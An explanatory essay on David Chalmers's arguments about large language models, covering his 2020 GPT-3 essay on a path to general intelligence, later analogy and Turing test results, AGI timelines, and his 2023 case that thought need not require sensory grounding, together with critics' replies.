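# David Chalmers on Large Language Models and General Intelligence, from GPT-3 to Sensory Grounding

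## GPT-3 and a possible path to general intelligence

David Chalmers is an Australian philosopher at New York University who works mainly on consciousness. He coined the term "the hard problem" for the question of why brain processes come with subjective experience. He has written about artificial intelligence since the early 1990s and discusses language models in detail in two texts, a short essay on GPT-3 from July 2020 and his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association from January 2023.

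A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text. After "the cat sat on the", it gives "mat" a high probability and "of" a very low one. It can write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text. A large language model is a language model built from a very large neural network, which is a web of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across many domains. Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter a good deal for judging Chalmers's forecasts.

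In a June 2026 podcast interview, *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (Hayes and Chalmers, 2026), Chalmers recalled studying mathematics in Australia and at Oxford, then writing to Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and moving to Indiana to take his PhD in Hofstadter's AI lab. Most AI researchers of the time wrote knowledge into their programs as explicit rules and symbols, but Hofstadter thought that symbols emerge from many simpler processes underneath. Chalmers therefore had reason to take seriously the idea that intelligence might emerge from something as unpromising as word statistics.

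### What GPT-3 was

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. That July, Chalmers published "GPT-3 and General Intelligence" on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, as one of nine pieces in the symposium *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. He described the model as a scaled-up version of GPT-2 with no major new technology, "100 times larger (98 layers and 175 billion parameters)" than its predecessor.

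The parameter count is right, but the layer count is slightly off. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), OpenAI's description of the model, lists 96 layers. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which makes GPT-3 about 117 times larger, so "100 times" is fair rounding. The argument doesn't depend on either number.

The way GPT-3 took on new tasks struck people in 2020. Earlier systems usually needed extra training, called fine-tuning, for each task. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from an instruction and a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. In the same symposium, Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, and GPT-3's method to taking the exam after looking at some sample questions.

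### The argument

Chalmers takes only a few paragraphs over his main claim and does not number the steps, but they come apart easily:

1. GPT-3's training is "mindless". It consists of analysing the statistics of language.
2. To predict text really well, a system needs some of the capacities that make up general intelligence.
3. GPT-3 has "glimmers" of them. It writes programs from informal instructions, plays chess and Go (not very well), and can even design machine learning models.
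4. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 brought large gains, so GPT-4 and later models may bring more.
5. Language models probably have limits of principle, for example in perception and action, but engineers may be able to couple them to other mechanisms that overcome those limits.

Chalmers concludes that GPT-3 suggests "a potential mindless path" to AGI. "Mindless" describes the training, not necessarily the system it produces. He claims only that there is now a path to explore, when there was none ten years earlier.

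The argument depends mostly on its second step. Text records what people do with their abilities, so a system that has to continue "348 + 291 =" must either have seen that sum before or be able to add. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to two early critics of GPT-3, collects OpenAI's results, which give some evidence that the model could add. It solved 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. When OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the subtraction problems, they found two with answers. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters solved only about 10% of three-digit problems. So GPT-3 learned the ability from text, mostly without memorizing answers, and the ability improved with scale. Accuracy fell quickly on longer numbers, to 25% on four-digit sums and 10% on five-digit ones.

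There is still a gap between steps two and three. Even if perfect prediction requires general abilities, good prediction might need only shortcuts that work for familiar text and fail elsewhere. Chalmers's favourite evidence became a long-running test of whether models rely on such shortcuts.

### The letter-string puzzles

Students in Hofstadter's lab used small analogy puzzles as a testbed for intelligence. If abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to? Copying the change literally replaces only the last letter and gives iijjkl, but most people treat each pair of letters as a unit and answer iijjll. Chalmers's fellow student Melanie Mitchell spent years writing Copycat, a program that solved such puzzles well. In the essay, Chalmers reported that Mitchell had tried GPT-3 on them and that it did "a reasonable job", answering iijjll, though it was not as good as Copycat. He found this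 remarkable for a program that had not been fine-tuned for the domain.

Chalmers was relying on informal trials Mitchell had posted on Twitter. Her systematic test, *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?*, came out on 5 August 2020, after his essay, and was less favorable to GPT-3. She gave the model each prompt five times. With no worked example, it never solved the paired-letter puzzle, and once it answered that this was a trick question. After one worked example, it solved a similar puzzle all five times. On a longer string of pairs, it succeeded twice in five tries after one example and once in five after two. It did better on some stranger problems, extending s-st-stu to s-st-stuv every time.

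Mitchell called the performance mixed and often surprising. She objected mainly to the worked examples in the prompts. People make analogies without practising on solved ones, and a model given examples may be copying the pattern of earlier answers without relating one change to another. GPT-3 could produce answers like iijjll, as Chalmers reported, but only when the prompt included worked examples.

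A later version of GPT-3 did not need the examples. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that it beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string problem. Critics then tried altered alphabets. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), found that GPT-3 did badly with a made-up alphabet while people stayed accurate. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reordered between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet in the prompt. If b and u have swapped places, "a u c d" is an ordinary run of four letters, and a solver who understands succession should find it almost as easy as "a b c d". On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The gap was narrower on problems with one added complication, such as the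 one with iijjkk, which are harder for humans than the anecdote suggests: people scored 36% and GPT-4 27%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions in a list, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions of letters and matched human participants. This result supports their explanation, but GPT-4 also usually reasoned at length before answering when it had code, whereas the prompt without code told it to give only the answer. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could generally name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet when asked directly.

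Results from later models support the critics. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), GPT-4o roughly matched adults on the ordinary alphabet. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 all did worse on Greek letters and worse again on symbols, while adults and children held steady. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), a smaller Llama 3.1 model became less accurate as the alphabet departed further from the usual one.

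The evidence on newer systems is thinner. Reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before answering, outperformed plain language models in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), but on grid puzzles, not letter strings. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two open models, one with about 4 billion parameters. After two examples, both largely solved the simple puzzle of moving the last letter forward but had much more trouble moving the first letter back. In May 2026, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* still used Lewis and Mitchell's figures for GPT-3 to GPT-4. Those figures are good evidence that early language models relied on familiar material, but we can infer little from them about the leading models of late 2026.

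### First answers, and two early critics

Chalmers also gave tentative answers about whether GPT-3 was intelligent, conscious or an agent. He leaned towards saying that it had at least a weak form of intelligence, if intelligence is judged by behaviour. He was open to the possibility that it was conscious, reasoning that if a worm with 302 neurons might be conscious, GPT-3 might be too, though he expected any such consciousness to be far simpler than a human's. When a reader asked in the comments whether the number of parameters was a reason to think so, Chalmers agreed that it was not, but said that rich information processing gives a reason not to rule consciousness out. He saw little sign of agency, since GPT-3 had no evident goals beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or to an engine that could drive them.

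Chalmers called understanding "the big question" because GPT-3 never connects its words to perception and action. He left the question unanswered, and suspected that such systems would force philosophers to split the concept of understanding into several.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, denied in the same symposium that GPT-3 was on any path to general intelligence. She argued that understanding is a labour rather than an act, because people build and repair a web of commitments over a lifetime, and each thing they say has to fit what they said before. GPT-3, in her view, has no history, so it makes meaning anew each time. Her example was an essay on whether AI can be conscious, in which the model reversed its position every few sentences. She expected the next, more powerful version to fail in the same ways.

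Chalmers's description of GPT-3 as a chameleon holds up well. Askell similarly observed that the model writes as Sarah if the user introduces herself as Sarah, who likes science, and as Bob if the user introduces himself as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Part of Chalmers's diagnosis also held for years. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, still listed continual learning and better long-term memory among the things AI lacked.

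Vallor's forecast did worse. By June 2026 Chalmers rated AI systems as better at philosophy than the average graduate student, which is hard to reconcile with essays that contradict themselves every few lines. Either a system can do much of what intelligence does without the lifelong labour she described, or longer training and longer prompts partly substitute for that labour. Her view that such a system still doesn't *understand* could be right in either case, but that would mean a system can perform well without understanding, which is roughly the splitting of concepts that Chalmers predicted.

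Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti were blunter in a 2020 article, dismissing the idea that GPT-3 was the beginning of a general form of AI as "merely uninformed science fiction". GPT-3 had failed their tests of mathematics, meaning and ethics. *Imitating Imitation* quotes and criticizes the mathematics and meaning tests. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, 6, for "x+4=10", but answered 50000 for "x+40000=100000". The error shows that GPT-3 was not a reliable calculator, but five-digit sums were a known weakness, and the test left out the three-digit arithmetic that best supports the opposite view.

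Floridi and Chiriatti's test of meaning was weaker. They asked GPT-3 how many feet fit in a shoe and got back a fragment of absurd dialogue. Their prompt ended with a stray quotation mark, which made it look like a line of speech in a story, and GPT-3, as a text predictor, continued the story. Their criticism is valid against anyone who thought GPT-3 was reliable. But Chalmers had already granted that its work was "full of glitches and mistakes" and had based his argument on where the technology was going, which tests of a single model cannot settle.

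### The forecasts against events

Chalmers made four predictions in the essay, most of them in passing.

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people cannot tell it from a human in a text conversation. Chalmers judged GPT-3 closer to passing this Turing test than any earlier system, but added that closer "does not mean 'close'". Later results supported his caution. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen found that judges took GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3, for a human in 20% of games. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 22%, the best version of GPT-4 49.7%, and real people 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they reported figures of 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

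In both of those tests, the judge talked to one partner at a time. In the harder, original form, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and must say which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with students and online workers. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to act as a shy 19-year-old who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that prompt. Judges mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Jones and Bergen call it a test of humanlikeness more than of intelligence.

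Machines went from "not close" to passing the Turing test, at least the short version, in under five years. In WashU's *Q&A*, an interview before a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, Chalmers called a machine passing the test "thinkable, maybe even happening". In June 2026 he put the best result at 74% (the figure in the study is 73%) and said that an expert judge with two hours would still notice differences. The study doesn't contradict this, since Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts. He also thought Turing had wanted the test to last for hours, but Turing suggested five minutes.

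Chalmers expected a trough of disillusionment to follow the "peak of inflated expectations" of 2020. He didn't say when it would come or how to measure it, so almost any dip in enthusiasm could count as confirming his prediction. Investors, at least, had not lost enthusiasm by January 2026, when Kahn wrote of trillions of dollars flowing into AI.

The forecast that models would be coupled to perception and action came true most plainly. In the June 2026 interview, Chalmers noted that models now routinely process images and audio, that engineers are connecting them to robot bodies, and that AI agents act on the internet and plan over long periods. It is disputed how far this overcomes the old limits. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued at Davos in January 2026 that language is the easy part, that AI still could not deal with the physical world, and that it would not reach human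 level by training on text.

The essay did not mention reinforcement learning, which later became part of how language models are trained. As Chalmers described it in 2026, GPT-3 was a pure text predictor, but from ChatGPT in late 2022 onwards developers also rewarded models for helpful answers and, more recently, for correct ones in mathematics and coding. The systems that people now discuss in connection with AGI are built on text prediction but also shaped by this further training, so their success supports the essay's second step less directly than it might seem to.

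Chalmers said that AGI was "probably decades away" but that the timelines were shortening. In a June 2026 interview, he said that as a student he would have guessed human-level AI might take a hundred years. According to an unofficial transcript, he added that progress over the past 15 years had been much faster than he and many others expected, and that people were now seriously asking whether human-level AI could come within five years. He rated current systems as at least equal to an average human in mathematics, coding and writing, but not yet equal to the very best.

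Whether "decades" was wrong depends on what counts as AGI, which Chalmers did not define in 2020. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a commentary in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case. Their standard is a system that can do "almost all" cognitive tasks a human can do, judged as we judge other people, by conversation and problem-solving. By that standard, AGI arrived less than six years after Chalmers wrote of "decades".

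Hassabis had said at Davos in January that AI was "nowhere near" AGI. His definition requires all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Much of the disagreement is over the word "almost". Yet Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036, which is at most sixteen years after the essay. Even by his stricter definition, "decades" looks too long. LeCun's position would most undermine Chalmers's, because LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end that will never lead to AGI.

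The *Nature* argument drew quick objections from philosophers on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the paper defines AGI by what humans can do, but calls it a bias when critics include bodily skills such as motor control. Tim Maudlin objected to its reliance on behaviour. He argued that a big enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent, so it matters how a system arrives at its answers. His objection also applies to Chalmers's 2020 view, which credited GPT-3 with intelligence only on the condition that behaviour is the measure. All these verdicts concern models from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have come out since. Better models can narrow the gap between "almost all" and "all", but they can't answer Maudlin's objection, because it concerns what goes on inside them.

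## Whether thought requires the senses

In the 2020 essay, Chalmers left open whether a system that never connects its words to perception and action could understand them. He took up the question again in his presidential address. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the published version, sets out the argument he wants to defeat:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
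2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

The second premise is old. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, Aquinas that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, and Hume that our simple ideas derive from simple impressions. Plato and Descartes disagreed.

The dispute reached AI through the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 posed the symbol grounding problem, which asks how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything. He gave the example of a person who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells this example. Harnad concluded that a symbol system needs sensorimotor capacities to connect its symbols to the things they stand for.

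A language model trained only on text looks a lot like that learner. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argued that word meaning must rest on perception and action, in AI systems as in people. The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words". The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a similar conclusion in 2020.

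### The sense-thought thesis

The second premise, which Chalmers calls the sense-thought thesis, is that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. The words "having had" allow for someone who loses every sense and goes on thinking.

The thesis has a human version, which covers only people, and an unrestricted version, which covers every possible thinker. Only the unrestricted version applies to machines. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the human version but rejected the unrestricted one, because they believed that angels and God think without senses. So two of the thinkers people quote most often for the thesis don't support the version that the argument against language models depends on.

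In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers notes that AI researchers use "grounding" roughly for processing caused by sensory inputs and the environment, while philosophers use it for the way less fundamental things consist in more fundamental ones. In the address he mostly avoids the word and asks whether a being could think without ever having had senses. If even one such being is possible, then thought as such does not need grounding in the senses, under either meaning of the word.

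Chalmers counts something as a sense if it has any one of three features: input from the outside world, sensory experience, or analog representation, meaning a picture-like format rather than a word-like one. Bodily senses count, but awareness of one's own thoughts does not. This broad definition helps his opponents, because the more things count as senses, the less a thinker needs in order to have one, and the harder it is to refute the thesis that thought requires the senses.

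This definition also has the odd consequence that a language model has a sense, since text is input from outside, which makes the first premise false. Few defenders of grounding would be satisfied with that, because they want a connection to apples and rain, not just to the words for them. Chalmers focuses almost entirely on the second premise.

### Could there be a pure thinker?

A pure thinker is a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. Chalmers excludes imagery because of a puzzle he credits, in a note, to Peter Unger. In the puzzle, an exact duplicate of a person who has lost all their senses comes into existence from nothing. The duplicate has never sensed anything, yet it is hard to deny that it thinks if the original does. Someone who holds that thought requires the senses could respond with the weaker claim that it requires imagery or something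 like it. A pure thinker would be a counterexample to that claim as well.

The nearest historical case is the floating man, a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. God creates a man fully formed, suspended in air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. But the man has senses that he isn't using, and he may still feel his body from within, so the case shows at most that a person can think while sensing nothing.

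Real people aren't better examples of thought without the senses. Helen Keller, who often comes up in these discussions, had touch, taste and smell, and was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks a human born with no senses at all would very probably never learn to think. He therefore imagines an AI that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes.

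Such a system seems conceivable. Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a defeater, which is a reason to think that we have not really conceived it or that conceivability is a poor guide to possibility in this case.

One kind of defeater would be a hidden essence of thought. People could once imagine water that was not H₂O, but given what we now know, such a liquid would only resemble water. Perhaps all human thinking likewise involves some underlying state that requires senses. The arithmetical AI would then only be doing something similar to thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thought is so tied to human beings, and adds that even if it were, a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks. The second reply is stronger, because critics of language models claim that the models lack something important,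 and showing that the word "thinking" doesn't apply to them would not establish that.

The other candidates are general theories of mind, and Chalmers answers them all in the same way. The weak version of concept empiricism says that *some* concepts consist partly of sensory experience or representation. That is plausible for "red", but it allows "two" to have no sensory part. The strong version says that all concepts do, which would rule out pure thinkers, but most researchers reject it. Chalmers thinks the psychological evidence favours a mixture, with abstract fields such as mathematics relying on non-sensory representations. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a leading strong empiricist about humans, allows that an AI might have concepts of another kind.

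Externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Again, this is plausible for thoughts about water, but much less plausible as a claim about all thoughts, including the thought that two plus two is four. The extended mind thesis, which Chalmers proposed with Andy Clark, holds that tools such as notebooks can form part of a person's thinking. Their argument compares processes outside the head with processes inside it, so it assumes that some thinking takes place entirely inside the head. Theories that tie thought to the body or to physical action also have weak and strong versions. Chalmers summarizes the pattern in his slides for the lecture *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023): "weak version doesn't suffice, strong version isn't plausible".

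The choice between a weak and a strong view leaves out a position in between. Someone could hold that no being can have *any* concepts unless it has a few that connect to the world through the senses. On this view "two" has nothing sensory in it, but only a creature that also has concepts like "red" or "wet" could think about two. This would rule out pure thinkers without the implausible claim that arithmetic is made of sensations. It is also close to Harnad's 1990 position, which required sensorimotor capacities in the system as a whole, not in every symbol. Chalmers could reply that the arithmetical AI still seems conceivable and that his opponent needs to explain the dependence. He would be right about that, but the choice between weak and strong doesn't by itself refute the in-between view.

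### Is conceivability a good guide here?

Chalmers calls his case "more of a brisk overview than a decisive argument", and a critic is most likely to challenge the step from conceivable to possible. We can easily imagine a machine that produces proofs about primes, but it is less clear what we add when we imagine that the machine is *thinking* about primes, which is the point at issue in Harnad's problem. Someone who doubts that ungrounded symbols can mean anything will say that we have only imagined a calculator and described it as thinking.

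Chalmers doesn't offer a full theory of what gives thoughts their content, but he refers to his earlier work, in which abstract concepts get their content from the role they play in reasoning. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue against theories of this kind in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). The paper is about language models, but its objection also applies to pure thinkers. According to such theories, a system means *and* by the word "and" if it moves from A and B to "A and B", and back again. But an electrical switch that turns on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure, and it means nothing. The pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B already stand for things that can be true or false.

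A pure thinker's A and B are thoughts by definition, so Chalmers can say that the condition is met. The critic can answer that this definition assumes what Chalmers had to show. Neither argument is decisive. But the objection from the switch doesn't favour the senses in particular, since it requires only that thoughts have content, whatever the source. Anyone who uses it to defend the sense-thought thesis still has to explain why a camera would help provide that content.

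### What it could and could not think

Chalmers holds that pure thinkers, if they are possible, could have the concepts of logic and mathematics, of themselves and their own thinking, and of objects, causes, laws and truth. These concepts are mostly structural, meaning that they do not depend on what any experience is like. A pure thinker could use them to think "I think, therefore I am". It could also have thoughts about the outside world, for example that another thinker exists, or that three quantities are related by a certain law. If it can observe its own thoughts, it might build a small science of what causes them.

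It would miss a good deal as well:

- It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud". At best it would know their structure, as a colour scientist who had never seen colour might.
- It would lack a full concept of dancing or walking, and would not know how to ride a bicycle.
- It could not think "that" about something in front of it, because it perceives nothing.
- It could not think about Barack Obama in the ordinary way, which takes some causal connection to the man. It could only form a description that happens to fit him.

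Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could grasp the mathematics of space but not the space we see around us. He is more cautious about time in the published text than in the lecture. His slides list time among the concepts available to a pure thinker, while in print he suggests that a pure thinker might acquire the concept by noticing that its thoughts follow one another.

### What language adds

A language model is not a pure thinker even if it thinks, because it receives and produces text. Chalmers therefore introduces the pure thinker/talker, which thinks, understands language and produces it, but has no other senses. It receives words in digital form, or perhaps by a sort of telepathy.

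Language supplies some of what a pure thinker lacks. A pure thinker/talker that receives sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii" can start to think about Obama himself, much as people who know him only from newspapers do. The word "Obama" reached it through a chain of speakers that began partly with the man, which provides the causal connection. The same goes for "water". The thinker/talker can even use "that person" to mean whoever a speaker has just pointed out.

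Chalmers adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Of two physically identical thinker/talkers, the one on Earth refers to H₂O when it uses the word "water" and the one on Twin Earth refers to XYZ, because they got the word from different communities.

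A thinker/talker still only partly understands "red". It can use the word correctly by linguistic deference, meaning by it whatever competent speakers mean, but it lacks the concept a sighted person has.

### Can a language model borrow reference?

Chalmers cites *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023), which applies the same idea to actual language models. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Luke, a logic student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, saying that he proved arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false *about Peano*, though everything he believes about the man fits Gödel. So his word is linked to Peano by the history of the name among the people he got it from, not by his own knowledge or experience. By contrast, ants that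 happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not refer to anyone.

The text a language model is trained on has the same kind of history as the sentence Luke read. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that what matters is whether the model belongs to our linguistic community, and that its lack of sensory contact is irrelevant. They do not settle whether it belongs. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and they leave open whether models have one.

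Hattiangadi and Schoubye say they do not. They point out that Saul Kripke, who helped develop the theory of borrowed reference, required an intention to borrow. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Intentions also settle ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention fixed the meaning of "bat" against all the other evidence.

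Their case that models lack such intentions rests on how the models work. Software first cuts text into pieces, called tokens, which often don't match meaningful words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, called a vector, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They also see no way for the network to detect that its input is language, since the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans.

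The claim about vectors is true only of the first step. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) explains that each layer of the network then updates a token's vector with information from the words around it. "Bat" starts with the same vector in a sentence about caves as in one about cricket, but ends up with a different vector in each. A model may therefore have internal states that separate the two meanings and affect what it writes, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves require of an implicit intention. Whether those states amount to concepts is still open, but looking only at the initial vectors can't settle it.

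Another of their arguments doesn't weaken Chalmers's position. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But Chalmers's twins are also identical inside and still refer to different liquids. If reference depends on surroundings, we should expect that models with the same parameters can also refer to different things.

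Other philosophers try to explain reference without the intention. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Koch holds that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because engineers built the model to continue past usage, and Pepp holds that mechanical repetition is enough. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) compares models to photocopiers. A photocopied page of a biography still refers to Shakespeare, even if the wind blew the page into the machine.

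These proposals may well show that a language model's words can refer, but Chalmers needs more than that. The photocopier does not think about Shakespeare. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise ask only whether a model's *words* refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A pure thinker/talker thinks by definition, so it has intentions and can borrow the name "Obama" to think about him. Whether a language model thinks is the point in dispute. Deference can extend what a thinking system can think about, but it cannot show that a system thinks.

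Lederman and Mahowald find one behaviour that copying has trouble explaining. Models can invent a name for something new, such as part of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters, and that name cannot inherit its reference from earlier text. The behaviour makes sense if the model intends the name to refer to that thing. If a system has whatever intentions best explain its behaviour, this would be evidence that models have intentions. Those who think intentions require consciousness or a particular inner mechanism will not be persuaded.

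### A narrower objection

Critics can also grant that an ungrounded thinker is possible and still deny that training on text produces one. Most of the debate since 2023 has been about language models, not pure thinkers. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the narrower claim that models exploit the grounding of the people who wrote their training text and have none themselves, "only borrowed patterns". Harnad's dictionary suggests the same worry, since his learner's difficulty is how to acquire a first meaning. Chalmers stipulates that his pure thinker already has concepts and never says how it got them. His own remark about humans born without senses shows that whether a thinker is possible and whether it would develop are separate questions, since such a person might be possible in principle and still never develop a thought.

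This retreat is legitimate, but the critics can no longer go directly from "no senses" to "no thought". They have to show what training on text fails to produce. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think it can produce quite a lot. In their view, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, even indirectly, and if training preserved the state *because* it carried that information. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. When developers then train a chatbot to give accurate answers, they favour states that track the facts.

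It follows that senses are neither necessary nor sufficient. A language model attached to a robot gains no new ability to refer to things just because another part of the system moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people, too, know of quarks and ancient cities only through others, though they concede that a text-trained model's complete dependence on others is a substantial difference. Their account concerns representation, and they say that a system can represent things without having a mind or understanding language.

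Chalmers claims to have rebutted one objection, and he lists others that he has not addressed, including arguments that thought requires biology or consciousness and the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots". Since then, Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued that language models do not think because they lack the rationality that thought requires. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that models might think purely by association, without reasoning, which would be a much more limited kind of thought than proving theorems about primes. Chalmers's address does not resolve this dispute. He concludes that the lack of senses is not in itself an obstacle to thought in a language model, and he says that he has not argued that any language model thinks.

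## Whether senses improve thinking in language models

Senses might improve thought even if thought doesn't require them. For example, people often use visual imagery on mathematical problems, though they could solve many of them without it. Near the end of his address, Chalmers asks whether multimodal models, which also process images or audio, similarly do better than text-only models on tasks given entirely in words. If they do, the sense-thought thesis could still be false, but critics could say that text-only models lack something that matters in practice.

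The lecture came before GPT-4, but the published version draws on that model's results. On 24 March 2023 Chalmers took up the question in a public debate at New York University. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announcement, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, lists Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning on the "yes" side, and Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison on the "no" side.

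In his slides for the debate, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) recalled the older expectation that multimodal models would do better than text-only models on tests of reasoning, and said this was now "not so clear". He accepted that images may carry extra data, but claimed that text-only models can do as well with enough text, so sensing does not enable a level of thinking that text can't.

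### The evidence of 2023

His main example was GPT-4, which came in versions with and without vision. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 34 results for both versions on exams and coding problems. The two versions tied on 25, the version with vision led on seven, and the version without it led on two. Both scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, GPT-4 scored 163 with vision and 157 without. It scored 60 with vision and 48 without on one school mathematics competition, but 30 with vision and 36 without on a related competition, so some of these differences are probably noise.

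Both versions took the same exams, but OpenAI supplied images for the questions that needed them. Some of the advantage may therefore come from seeing a diagram rather than from reasoning better about text. This flaw strengthens Chalmers's case, since the advantage was small even with the images. A more serious problem is that OpenAI did not explain how it trained either version. If the version without vision was the same model with its image input switched off, it had already learned from images, and we cannot tell from the ties whether that learning helped.

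Chalmers also cited work by Pavlick and colleagues. He took it to suggest that text-only models acquire a "space" of colours or directions with nearly the same structure as a multimodal model's, but neither of the two experiments he cited included a multimodal model.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, put colour words into identical simple sentences and took the vectors that three text-only models produced for them. They compared the distances between the vectors for 18 common colour words with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.24 for the best layer of BERT and 0.23 for the best layer of ELECTRA. An older and simpler kind of word vector also scored 0.23.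 A second method, which fitted a linear map from the word vectors to the colours, found a much closer match. The models had clearly learned something about how colours are arranged, but a correlation of 0.24 is much too low to show "nearly the same structure".

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, represented small worlds as text. For instance, a grid of zeros with a single 1 in the top right corner stood for "northeast". They put examples of some directions in GPT-3's prompt and tested it on others. To rule out memorized answers, they also rotated the compass, so that "north" might mean east, and as a further control they assigned the words at random. On its first guess, GPT-3 named the unseen direction 30% of the time in the normal world, 29% in the rotated ones and 8% in the random one. For colours, written as numerical codes, the figures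 were 23%, 21% and 11%. Much smaller models performed at about chance on the directions. GPT-3 was therefore using the relations between the words, though it often failed, and the world it mapped them onto was itself text.

### The same information in words

Chalmers suspects that when images help, they supply facts that the training text happens to lack. For a fairer comparison, he proposes spelling out all of a multimodal model's image data in text and training a text-only model on that text. He expects the two models to perform about equally well if they are similar in size and design and powerful enough, because a powerful model can easily translate between the formats.

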